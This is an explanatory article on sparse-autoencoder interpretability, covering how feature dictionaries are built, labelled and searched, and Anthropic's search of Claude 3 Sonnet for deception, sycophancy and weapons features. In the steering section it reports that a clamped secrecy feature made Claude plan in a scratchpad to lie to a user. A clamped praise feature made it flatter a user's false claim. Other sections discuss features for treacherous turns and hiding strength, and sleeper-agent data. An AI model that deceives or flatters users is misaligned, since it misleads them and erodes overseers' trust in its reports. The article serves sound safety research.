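# Searching sparse-autoencoder dictionaries for deception, sycophancy and weapons features in Claude and Gemma

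## How a dictionary of features is built, labelled and searched

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a language model as a sum of a few parts from a very large set. Researchers call the parts features and the set a dictionary. Ideally, each feature represents something a person can recognise, such as a city, a programming error or a flattering remark. A dictionary can hold millions of features, too many to read through, so a second language model usually writes a short label for each.

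Since 2024, researchers have searched such dictionaries for features connected with deception, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and weapons, mainly in Anthropic's Claude models and in Gemma, which Google releases for anyone to download. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) described the hope that features might one day reliably show whether a model is lying, or reveal when it is helping someone build a bioweapon. The paper added that its results did not yet show any feature to be useful for safety.

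### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next token from the ones before it. For every token it holds a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of one layer as

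$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$. $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ is the attention module, which brings in information from other tokens. $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$ is the multi-layer perceptron, which processes each token on its own, and $h'_\ell$ is the vector once attention has made its addition. (The formula omits some rescaling.) This running total is the residual stream. At any depth it equals the token's starting vector plus everything that the layers so far have added, so it makes a natural place to look for what the model has worked out. The numbers found at a given place for a given token are the activations there.

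Most neurons, the single units inside the multi-layer perceptron, respond to several apparently unrelated things, so reading activations one neuron at a time usually doesn't isolate a single concept. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by storing them as directions nearly at right angles, so that each neuron takes part in many of them. Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, and they cite work in which neurons mix meanings even though there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Single coordinates in the residual stream are even less likely to match concepts, because no operation there singles out the individual axes and a meaningful direction can point anywhere.

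A feature is such a direction, together with a number for how strongly it is present at each token. Most features in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet do not appear to match any single neuron closely. Templeton and colleagues compared a random sample of these features with every neuron in the earlier layers, and for 82% of them the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

### How the autoencoder rewrites a vector

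The autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns the model's vector into feature activations, and the decoder turns those activations back into an approximation of the vector. The language model itself stays frozen throughout. In the version that Templeton and colleagues trained, the encoder computes

$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + c_i)$$

and the decoder computes

$$\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{b} + a_1\mathbf{d}_1 + a_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + a_F\mathbf{d}_F$$

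Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector, with $D$ numbers in it, and $F$ is the number of features, normally much larger than $D$. $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the list of encoder weights for feature $i$, and $c_i$ is a constant for that feature. ReLU is the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The result, $a_i$, is the activity of feature $i$. On the decoder side, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction belonging to feature $i$, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant vector, and $\mathbf{r}$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts all the weights and constants to make this loss small:

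$$L = \mathrm{mean}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\,|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{r}|^2 + \lambda\,\big(a_1|\mathbf{d}_1| + \dots + a_F|\mathbf{d}_F|\big)\right]$$

The mean is taken over many activation vectors, and the vertical bars denote the ordinary length of a vector. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on each active feature in proportion to its strength, scaled by $\lambda$, which keeps most features at zero. The penalty is also multiplied by the length of the feature's decoder direction, because otherwise training could lower it by shrinking every $a_i$ and stretching the directions to compensate, without changing anything else.

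A toy example illustrates the trade-off. The model's vector has two numbers, and the dictionary has three features with invented names. All the constants are zero, and each feature's encoder weights equal its decoder direction, though this need not be true in real autoencoders. The example token has the vector $\mathbf{x} = (-2,\ 3.5)$.

| Feature | Direction | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
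| flattery | (1, 0) | −2.0 | 0 |
| secrecy | (−0.6, 0.8) | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| explosives | (−0.6, −0.8) | −1.6 | 0 |

Only "secrecy" is active. The reconstruction is 4.0 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−2.4, 3.2), which misses the true vector by (0.4, 0.3), a squared error of 0.25. A perfect reconstruction would have secrecy at 4.375 and flattery at 0.625, but its activations add up to 5 instead of 4. With $\lambda$ = 0.5, the one-feature reconstruction has a loss of 0.25 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.25, lower than the perfect one's 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, the losses are 0.65 and 0.50, so the perfect reconstruction has the lower loss. Whether this token is said to contain flattery therefore depends partly on the researchers' choice of $\lambda$.

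The toy example also shows shrinkage, a known defect in which the penalty makes features look weaker than they are. At $\lambda$ = 0.5, lowering secrecy from 4.0 to 3.75 slightly reduces the loss, because the penalty falls by more than the error rises. Later designs try to avoid this. Google's two public sets of Gemma dictionaries, Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2, use a function named JumpReLU, which leaves an activation at full size if it passes a threshold learned for that feature and sets it to zero otherwise.

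When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same model, one broad feature often gives way to several narrow ones with similar directions, an effect they call feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" feature in their smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half the features recur when researchers repeat the training from a different random start, though broader clusters of meaning are more stable. It is therefore risky to speak of *the* deception feature of a model, because a search covers only one dictionary and another may divide the subject differently.

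### How a feature gets its label

Training produces directions without labels. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives two ways to find out what a direction stands for: look at the inputs on which it is most active, or change it and observe the effect. Labels typically come from the first method.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open version of the procedure. They ran ten million tokens of web text through the model they were studying and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they picked 40 snippets of 32 tokens, marked the active tokens, and asked another model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, for a short description of the pattern. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) used the same method on Pythia, Llama and Gemma models, drawing four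 snippets from each of ten bands of activation strength. In one set of snippets from a July 2024 post by EleutherAI, the research group where the pipeline began, the marked words are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and "idioms" would be a fair label.

The label depends on which snippets the labelling model is given. If it is given only the strongest examples, it tends to write a specific label that fits those but misses the weaker ones. Examples from the whole range of activation strengths give broader labels, sometimes too broad to mean much.

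A new label is a guess, so it needs to be tested on text that the labelling model has not seen. EleutherAI treats the label as a classifier and tests whether someone given only the label can tell which texts activate the feature. Its example is a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad because it covers many inactive cases as well as every active one, while "stop after don't" is too narrow because it misses the cases after "won't". Paulo and colleagues compared several ways of scoring labels on this basis and checked them against human ratings of 81 labels.

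| Score | What the scoring model does with the label | Rank correlation with human ratings | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation at every token | 0.60 | $3,600 |
| Detection | Picks out the texts in which the feature is active | 0.59 | $588 |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether the marked tokens are the active ones | 0.69 | $676 |
| Embedding | Compares label and text by closeness of meaning | 0.32 | about $50 |

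The first three costs assume Llama 70B as the scorer, and the simulation figure is for the cheaper of two versions. Writing labels for a million features costs about $200, much less than checking them well.

To check feature labels for Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic also had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, grade text snippets from 0 (the label was unrelated to the text) to 3 (the label cleanly identified the active words). For four hand-picked features, the strongest activations matched the labels very well and weaker ones matched less well. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to determine how reliably a feature becomes active on text that matches its label. This matters for anyone searching for deception, because a feature can have an accurate label and still be inactive on most deceptive text.

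When a feature is scored by its label, a poor score can mean that the feature is unclear or only that the label is bad. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) calls the reliance on written descriptions problematic and proposes tests that don't use them, so that how a description was written no longer affects the feature's score.

Even a label with a perfect score describes only the text a feature responds to, not what the feature makes the model do. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model more likely to produce words about reputation, although no simple description fits the texts in which it is active. EleutherAI found a similar feature in Pythia. It was active on various prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation marks, and only the tokens it made more likely ("her", "she", "herself") revealed its function. Such features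 may not be rare. When Paulo and colleagues scored labels by how well they described a feature's effects, the features that did badly on the ordinary test did slightly better on average. Conversely, Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature could, in principle, respond consistently to something and have no function.

### Three ways to search

**Keyword search** finds labels that contain a given word or word stem. The stem "decept" matches "deception" and "deceptive" but not "deceive" or "lying".

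**Semantic search** finds labels close in meaning to a query, even when the wording differs. Another network turns the query and the labels into vectors called text embeddings, which lie near each other when the texts have similar meanings. The search then ranks the labels by their closeness to the query. The 0.32 in the table above is a reason to treat these rankings as rough, since it comes from matching labels to texts by the same kind of measure.

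**Prompt search** starts from an example text instead of a description. The researcher runs the text through the model and lists the features that become active. Researchers often keep only the features that are active on several related texts and inactive on a contrasting one. The features can be ranked by how strongly they activate or by attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributes to a particular output. The researcher calculates attribution by multiplying a feature's activation by the effect that a small push along its direction would have on the choice between two possible next tokens.

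Keyword and semantic search both search the labels, so they miss anything the labelling model failed to describe. They need no access to the running model, which makes them the quickest methods for an outsider. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) provides a searchable map of 16,384 labelled Gemma Scope features, and the website Neuronpedia gives access to many more. Prompt search finds features that are active on a chosen text, so it can find a feature with a bad label or none. Templeton and colleagues relied mainly on prompts, and found that reading the labels afterwards made the results much easier to understand. But the features a prompt search returns may be responding to the text's punctuation, its format or a stray word.

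### Steering and clamping

To learn what a feature does, researchers change its strength while the model runs, which is called steering, and observe the output. Clamping is a form of steering that fixes the feature at a set value, often a multiple of its highest value in a reference dataset, so "clamped to 5×" means five times that maximum.

Suppose the flattery feature in the toy dictionary has never exceeded 1. Clamping it to five times that maximum changes the decoder's sum from (−2.4, 3.2) to (2.6, 3.2). Templeton and colleagues then add back the part of the original vector that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, here (0.4, 0.3), so the later layers receive (3.0, 3.5) instead of (−2.0, 3.5). Only the flattery direction changes. They do this at every token. Hussein and colleagues describe a simpler procedure that puts the altered reconstruction straight into the model, so the intervention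 also removes the part the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp features outside their observed range to get an interesting effect, perhaps because related features normally rise together and steering changes only one. At around 100 times the observed maximum, the model typically broke down, for example by repeating one token endlessly. Steering is still much better evidence of a feature's function than its label is, but one striking output is a weak test. Barez and colleagues propose asking whether removing the feature removes the behaviour, whether activating it alone produces the behaviour, and whether the effect matches the concept without others mixed in.

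### A topic and a behaviour

A feature labelled "lying and deceit" may track deception as a topic without tracking whether the model is deceiving anyone. Language models often encounter the topic in novels, court reports and articles on how to spot a cheat, and a feature that is active on such passages will correctly get that label. It should also be active when a model writes an honest summary of a perjury trial. But it may well stay at zero when a model tells a user something that it represents internally as false, because nothing in the words concerns deceit. Templeton and colleagues similarly distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying.

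The example texts used to label the Claude 3 Sonnet features came from the Pile and Common Crawl, two large research collections of text, and included none of the human-assistant dialogues on which Anthropic fine-tunes Claude. A feature active only when Claude deceives the person it is talking to would therefore be labelled from texts in which that never happens. Activity on a sinister topic also doesn't show that the model is using the feature for a sinister purpose. Templeton and colleagues suggest that a model might use a feature about dangerous AI while explaining that its training made it harmless.

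If a model starts to lie when researchers steer a feature far above its normal range, they learn that the feature *can* produce lies. Steering alone doesn't show whether the feature is active when the model lies on its own. To test that, researchers need to leave the feature alone and compare its activity in examples where the model lies with its activity in closely matched examples where the model tells the truth.

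## How Anthropic searched Claude 3 Sonnet, and what it found

Anthropic left that comparison for later when it ran the first search of this kind on a large commercial model. It searched Claude 3 Sonnet, its middle-sized model released in March 2024, and published the results that May in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. (A version appeared on arXiv, a public archive of research papers, in May 2026.) Most earlier work with sparse autoencoders used small models, and Templeton and colleagues had the more basic aim of testing whether the method would find recognisable features in a much larger one. They also looked for features that bear on safety.

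### Three dictionaries of one layer

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders of different sizes on the residual stream at the middle layer. They used the fine-tuned model that the public was using at the time, not the pretrained base model.

| Dictionary | Features | Dead features | Live features (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
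| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

A dead feature is one that was never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The largest dictionary is eight times the size of the middle one but has only about four times as many live features. The prefix of a feature's number shows which dictionary it belongs to, so 34M/24580545 is from the largest.

Templeton and colleagues trained on the residual stream partly because it is smaller than the activity inside a multi-layer perceptron, so training takes less compute. A model may also build up one concept over several layers, and the residual stream adds their contributions together, so a dictionary trained there has a better chance of capturing the whole concept. They chose the middle of the model because they expected it to hold abstract concepts, but the dictionaries may miss anything the model computes well before or well after the midpoint.

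On an average token, fewer than 300 features are active in each dictionary. This makes prompt search practical, because researchers rank a few hundred features per token instead of millions. The features account for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, and searching the dictionaries can't reveal what is in the remaining 35% or less.

The training text for the dictionaries resembled part of Claude's pretraining data. Like the texts behind the labels, it contained no dialogue between a human and an assistant, which is how people normally use Claude. An autoencoder learns a feature only if that feature helps to reconstruct the activations in its training data. If some internal state arises only when Claude is answering a user, nothing in training would have led the dictionaries to include a feature for it. Templeton and colleagues list the lack of dialogue among the superficial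 limitations of their work. They take some encouragement from the way the features carry over to material absent from training, including images, though this doesn't make up for any features the dictionaries failed to learn.

The size of a dictionary also limits what a search can find. To estimate by how much, Templeton and colleagues took words for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and compared how often each occurs in text with whether each dictionary has a feature for it. A dictionary has an even chance of including a concept when the concept's frequency is slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, that is a little under one mention in every 12 million tokens. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live features. Claude can name all of London's boroughs, but the largest dictionary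 has features for only about 60% of them. Lying and flattery are common in ordinary text, so the dictionaries probably have general features for them. A concept as specific as an AI system hiding its abilities during a test may well have no feature of its own.

### Starting from prompts

Templeton and colleagues searched for features mainly with prompts rather than by looking for words in the labels. They then used the labels to see quickly what each result was roughly about.

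In the simplest version, they used a single prompt and looked at one of its tokens. For "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features in the largest dictionary are:

1. the Golden Gate Bridge itself
2. the word "bridge" in several languages
3. words in phrases that involve "Golden Gate"
4. the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges
5. landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square

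Even for a phrase this unambiguous, several of the top features relate more to the wording than to the bridge. A sentence about a man who lies to his sister about money would probably return features for sisters, money and the word "lies", perhaps ahead of any about deceit.

Templeton and colleagues therefore often used sets of prompts. They kept the features that were active on every positive example and, in many searches, dropped any that were also active on a negative one:

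$$\text{kept} = \big(A(p_1)\cap\dots\cap A(p_m)\big)\setminus\big(A(n_1)\cup\dots\cup A(n_k)\big)$$

$A(p)$ is the set of features active on prompt $p$, usually at its last token. The $p$'s are the positive prompts and the $n$'s are the negative ones. Claude wrote the prompts for some topics. For example, the researchers asked it for examples of AIs pretending to be good.

One published example shows how much the results depend on the negative prompts. The four positive prompts were questions to Claude about itself, such as what it is like to be Claude and how it feels. The single negative prompt, in the same format, was a question about the weather. Templeton and colleagues list twelve features that passed the filter. The top one is a feature for people who say they are fine when they may not be. Others concern ghosts and souls, androids, being trapped, and an AI that becomes self-aware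 and escapes human control. But the list also includes features for quotation marks, negation and first-person words such as "I" and "me". A question about the weather differs from a question about feelings in many ways besides its subject, and any of those differences can let a feature pass the filter. A researcher who looked for deception by comparing lies with unrelated small talk would have the same problem.

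For one search, Templeton and colleagues used more than a handful of prompts. They took a small set of secure and insecure code samples, adapted from Anthropic's earlier work on sleeper agents (models that researchers train to misbehave only when a trigger appears), and fitted a linear classifier to the feature activities. The classifier gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted activities and sorts each sample by whether the total passes a threshold. Features with large weights are good candidates for whatever separates the two groups. This search involved 1M/570621, a feature active on security vulnerabilities in code. They did not do the same for deception, for which the obvious dataset would have been a set of lies and closely matched honest answers.

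Once they had one interesting feature, they could look for others that point in nearly the same direction. The measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)=\frac{\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j}{|\mathbf{d}_i|\,|\mathbf{d}_j|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 for two features with the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. Near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Anthropic found features for Alcatraz, the 1906 earthquake and *Vertigo*, the Hitchcock film set in San Francisco. Searching for nearby features takes little compute and should be useful when a large dictionary has split one concept into many, but it requires a known feature to start from.

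Templeton and colleagues don't say how they found most of the individual features they published, but they list secrecy and sycophancy among seven that they found quickly using only one or two positive and negative examples. They cite this speed as one advantage of dictionaries over linear probes. A probe is a direction that researchers compute from examples of one concept, so each new concept may need its own examples. A dictionary takes a great deal of computation to train, but each search afterwards takes very little.

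Templeton and colleagues also argue that a dictionary can reveal features nobody thought to look for. Their example is Othello-GPT, a small model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. It represents whether each piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, but researchers first assumed it would represent each piece as black or white. They point out that dictionary learning would not have required that assumption. This advantage applies most clearly to prompt search, because someone who searches labels for a word has already decided what the concept is.

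### Ranking by attribution

A feature can be strongly active and still make no difference to what the model writes next. For this reason Templeton and colleagues also ranked features by attribution. For two possible next tokens, $A$ and $B$, the attribution of feature $i$ at one position is

$$\mathrm{attribution}_i = a_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{g}),\qquad \mathbf{g}=\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}(\ell_A-\ell_B)$$

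where $a_i$ is the feature's activity and $\mathbf{d}_i$ its direction, as before. $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the model's raw scores for the two tokens. The gradient $\mathbf{g}$ has one entry for each number in the activation vector, giving how fast the gap between the scores would grow if that number rose slightly.

In the toy dictionary, "secrecy" had an activity of 4.0 and the direction (−0.6, 0.8). If $\mathbf{g}$ is (0.8, 0.6), then $\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{g}$ is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, so the attribution is zero however active the feature is. If $\mathbf{g}$ is (−0.5, 0.5), then $\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{g}$ is 0.7 and the attribution is 4.0 × 0.7 = 2.8.

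Attribution assumes that the effect of changing a feature is proportional to the size of the change. Researchers can measure the effect directly with ablation, in which they set the feature to zero at one position, rerun the rest of the model and record how the output changes. Ablation takes a separate run for every active feature at every position, so Templeton and colleagues often used attribution to make a shortlist first.

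Their best-known example is an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant played. To complete it, Claude must work out where Bryant played, which state that is in, and what the state's capital is. The researchers measured how much each feature favoured "Sacramento", the right answer, over "Albany", the most likely other capital that is a single token. The five features with the largest ablation effects nearly match these steps, as they were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team.

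The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation on this prompt, the California feature ranked 97th, and the Los Angeles feature, which is active on local telephone numbers, ranked 162nd. Someone reading down a list of the most active features would probably have stopped long before reaching any of them.

| Features ranked by | Top ten also in the top ten by ablation | Correlation with ablation effect |
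|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3 | 0.12 |
| Attribution | 8 | 0.81 |

The middle column covers only the Bryant prompt. The correlations also include a second prompt, in which John says he wants to be alone and Claude has to complete "John feels" with "sad" or "happy". On that prompt, the top two features by attribution were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. The top features by activation were several for the start of the text, then one that also ranked high by attribution, one for "be" in phrases like "want to be", and one for the word "alone".

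Templeton and colleagues then asked about the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead. The Bryant and Lakers features still had the largest effects, but the California and Los Angeles features now had little effect, as they should if the method finds features relevant to the question and not just to its general subject. They admit that the example is somewhat cherry-picked. With some other baseline tokens, the method found vaguer features about trivia or geography. On some other prompts, it found mostly features tied to the input or the output, perhaps because the intermediate reasoning happened in other layers. The correlation also rests on only two prompts, so I would trust the direction of the result more than the figure of 0.12.

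*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) supports the direction of this finding. It gives each feature two scores, both based on the tokens that the feature most directly promotes. The input score measures how well those tokens match the text on which the feature is active, and the output score measures how well they match what the model writes when researchers steer with the feature. Features with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores had relatively little effect, even when they looked relevant to the concept.

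Attribution also helped with refusals. When someone asks Claude how to make methamphetamine and the answer begins with "I", a general harm feature has the highest attribution for "cannot" as the next word. This feature is active on text about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. Templeton and colleagues describe no similar ranking for a deceptive or flattering answer. They therefore probably found their deception and sycophancy features mostly by checking which features were active on chosen prompts, which is a reason to expect those features to follow the subject of a text more closely than what Claude is about to do.

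### The deception and manipulation features

An appendix lists 90 features that might be relevant to safety, 68 from the largest dictionary and 22 from the smallest. Claude wrote most of the labels and the researchers wrote some by hand. The list includes features on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and on bomb-making. Under "Deception and social manipulation" there are ten:

| Feature | Published label, in paraphrase |
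|---|---|
| 34M/31338952 | Someone or something that has been deceived |
| 34M/25989927 | People who trick or fool others |
| 34M/20985499 | People who mislead each other, or institutions that mislead the public |
| 34M/25694321 | Befriending someone with a hidden motive |
| 1M/705666 | Looking harmless while being dangerous |
| 34M/12576250 | Text that gives an opinion or takes a position |
| 34M/19922975 | Empathy, or sharing another person's experience |
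| 34M/23320237 | Pretending to do something, or lying about having done it |
| 34M/29589962 | People who reveal their real goals once something sets them off |
| 34M/24580545 | Lying low or keeping up a pretence until the time is right |

Most of these labels describe people deceiving other people, and none mentions an AI system or an assistant. The labels for opinions and empathy look out of place, and Templeton and colleagues don't explain why those features are on the list. The features may have been active on prompts about manipulation, or the labels may be too broad.

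Several of the other features overlap, since fooling people, misleading people and lying about what one has done are hard to tell apart. This may be feature splitting, which Templeton and colleagues say could produce misleading results.

The main text highlights five features under deception, power-seeking and manipulation, including two from the table above. For each feature, it shows a few of the twenty texts that activate the feature most.

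| Feature | Name in the main text | Texts that activate it most |
|---|---|---|
| 34M/21750411 | Influence / manipulation | Tips on staying on a boss's radar; the way to a man's heart through his stomach |
| 34M/29589962 | Treacherous turns | A buyer who changes course once the deal is done; a website that brings in advertising once it dominates |
| 34M/24580545 | Biding time / hiding strength | Characters who wait years for revenge; an army not yet strong enough to fight |
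| 1M/268551 | Secrecy or discreetness | Black-ops missions; donations under another name; secret court orders |
| 34M/18151534 | Self-improving AI | Discussion of AI systems that program better AI systems |

Some of this is quite innocent. Cooking someone dinner to win their affection is influence, but few people would call it deception.

"Treacherous turn" is a term from writing on AI risk for a system that behaves well while it is weak and turns on its makers once it is strong enough. The texts printed for 34M/29589962 concern companies, a prosecutor who needn't keep a promise after a confession, and a woman who might run off once things go her way. None is about AI. The appendix label, about people exposing their true goals, is closer to these texts. The name in the main text is the researchers' interpretation. It may be a good one, since the pattern is the same, but someone who saw only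 the name would probably expect a feature about scheming AI systems.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a response to the paper, objects that naming a feature after its strongest examples creates a false sense of security. According to the post, the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active mostly on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues accept that features become less specific at low strengths, but they expect very weak activations to mean little and argue that the strongest ones affect the model's behaviour most.

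That defence is reasonable for steering with a feature but weaker for catching a model lying, because a subtle lie in a polite answer might activate the feature only weakly, and the label is least reliable for weak activations. The detailed grading by Claude 3 Opus doesn't show how reliable the label is for a deception feature, since it covered four features chosen for being easy to interpret, none of which concerned deception.

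### The sycophancy features

Templeton and colleagues describe three features related to sycophancy:

- 34M/19922975, "Empathy / 'yeah me too'", is active when one speaker claims to share another's situation. In the printed examples, which read like film dialogue, someone is an orphan too, or drinks too, or also has braces.
- 1M/847723, "Sycophantic praise", is active on extravagant flattery, such as a toast to the Emperor Nero or a servant telling his master that his wisdom is beyond question. (One caption misprints its number as 1M/844723.)
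- 34M/19415708, "Sarcastic praise", is active on mock compliments. Many of the examples come from online arguments, where people congratulate one another on their enormous intellects.

The appendix has no heading for sycophancy. It lists the empathy feature under deception and the sarcastic one under "Bias and misinformation", and leaves out the sycophantic praise feature, which is the most relevant of the three.

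In AI research, sycophancy usually means something narrower than flattery. Anthropic defines it as a model's tendency to give answers that match what the user believes or wants instead of truthful ones. A model that calmly agrees when a user gets a date wrong is being sycophantic, even if it offers no praise. Saying "me too" isn't sycophantic when it's true, and the orphan in the example may really be an orphan. The three features cover the vocabulary and manner of flattery, but the example texts don't show whether any of them is active when Claude gives way to a user's mistake. Steering with the praise feature makes Claude flatter a user who makes a false claim, but it forces the feature far above its normal range.

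### Why such features are expected

Templeton and colleagues did not find this surprising. A model's wide range of training text includes many stories of betrayal, yes-men and killer robots, and the model needs some way to represent them to predict what comes next. It was also well known that models can lie or flatter, especially after a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round their safety training. Templeton and colleagues concluded that the mere existence of these features should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. Anthropic explained that the sycophancy feature, for example, means only that Claude *could* be sycophantic.

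I think this is right. Templeton and colleagues believe their dictionaries may have orders of magnitude fewer features than the model does, so finding no deception feature would also be very weak evidence about whether the model deceives people.

Features often respond both to discussion of a concept and to instances of it, which the researchers see as a reason for optimism about detecting bad behaviour. For example, the feature for security vulnerabilities is active on articles about insecure code and on the insecure code itself. If that holds generally, a dictionary trained on text that only discusses deception might still detect deception when it happens.

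Someone who understands code can find a vulnerability by reading it, but can't always detect a lie from its wording. The code example therefore gives no particular reason to think that a feature learned from stories about liars would respond when Claude tells a lie.

Templeton and colleagues were more interested in when the features are active. They wanted to know which ones activate during jailbreaks, when someone asks Claude about its goals, and in models trained as sleeper agents. They also warned that a feature's effects might differ from what its activating texts suggest. They had seen no evidence of this, and they used steering to check.

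## Testing the Claude 3 Sonnet features by steering

Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet with features about bridges, faulty code, secrecy, flattery and several other subjects. At each token they went through the same steps:

1. Take the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ at the middle layer.
2. Run it through the autoencoder to get the feature activities and the reconstruction $\mathbf{r}$.
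3. Subtract to find the error, $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{r}$.
4. Replace the activity $a_i$ of the chosen feature with a fixed value $c$ and decode again, which gives $\mathbf{r}' = \mathbf{r} + (c - a_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$.
5. Add the error back and pass the result to the later layers.

Because $\mathbf{r} + \mathbf{e}$ is the original vector, the later layers receive

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (c - a_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

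Clamping a feature to $c$ adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations, so nothing changes if $c$ equals the feature's current activity. If the researchers left out the reconstruction error, a strange answer might come from that omission instead of from the feature.

The size of the addition varies from token to token. In the toy dictionary, "secrecy" had an activity of 4.0, so clamping it to 10 adds six times its direction. At a token where secrecy is inactive, the same clamp adds ten times its direction. Clamping gives the feature the same value at every token, so it no longer gives later layers information about which parts of the text involve a secret.

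The encoder never produces a negative activity, but researchers can set $c$ below zero, which subtracts the direction. When Templeton and colleagues set a feature for dialogue and assistants (1M/80091) to −2 times its maximum and asked Claude who it was, Claude answered that it was a person who was there to help, instead of introducing itself as an AI made by Anthropic.

The clamp applies to the user's words as well as Claude's, so the feature may change an answer by pushing Claude to write differently or by changing how Claude reads the question. Anthropic's follow-up study, *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024), lists this among its limitations and suggests steering only the response tokens.

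### Why the values had to be so large

Templeton and colleagues mostly tried values between −10 and 10 times a feature's observed maximum, and the strength needed differed from feature to feature. They guess that related features normally rise together. If so, a film scene in which a courtier flatters a king would activate features for praise, royalty and exclamations, whereas in a steering test the praise feature has to produce the whole effect alone. This could help explain why steering can need values above the observed maximum, and shrinkage may contribute a little too.

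Later work fits this guess. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), which tried several steering methods and tasks, reports that choosing only the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer. Features whose directions resemble that of a probe for the behaviour tend to steer about equally well, which suggests adding split features to the selection. If the largest Claude dictionary divides deceit among ten neighbouring features, raising all ten modestly would be a more natural test than raising one to five times its maximum.

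Strong steering in either direction also lowers the model's accuracy. Anthropic steered 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet at nine strengths between −20 and 20, and tested the model on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU (general knowledge) and PubMedQA (biomedical research). For every feature, accuracy stayed fairly steady between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range.

In one example from *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, Durmus et al. (2024) had Claude complete a sentence that began "I asked the nurse a question, and" while they raised the activation of a feature for awareness of gender bias.

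| Steering factor | What Claude wrote |
|---|---|
| 0 | Six possible endings, with both "he" and "she" |
| 5 | One ending with "she", then a comment that most nurses have historically been women |
| 12 | A rambling remark about the shortage of men in elementary teaching, with no completed sentence |

Templeton and colleagues ran their secrecy and flattery tests at 5 times the maximum, which is at the edge of the safe range if the two studies use the same scale. They set a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times the maximum, well outside that range, and Claude then alternated between racist tirades and attacks on itself for having written them.

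### Secrecy, praise and scam emails

To test the secrecy feature, Templeton and colleagues clamped 1M/268551 to 5 times its maximum activation and gave Claude a scratchpad to write out its thoughts before answering. In it, Claude planned to lie to the user and keep a secret. The scratchpad is more informative than a false answer alone because it records an intention to mislead, while a false answer could be an ordinary mistake.

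Still, the feature is labeled "secrecy or discreetness", and keeping a secret doesn't require a lie. Its top texts include covert missions, so it may represent concealment in general, and lying may just be the way Claude concealed something here. A useful follow-up would be to give the steered model a password and have the user ask for it. If the model openly declines to share the password, "secrecy" is a good label, and if it denies having one, the feature has more to do with lying.

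In the praise test, a user claims to have come up with a new saying, "Stop and smell the roses". Without steering, Claude replies that the idiom dates back to at least the 1800s, but adds that it's a good one anyway. With feature 1M/847723 set to 5 times its maximum activation, Claude calls the saying brilliant and tells the user, "I am in awe of your unparalleled eloquence and creativity!"

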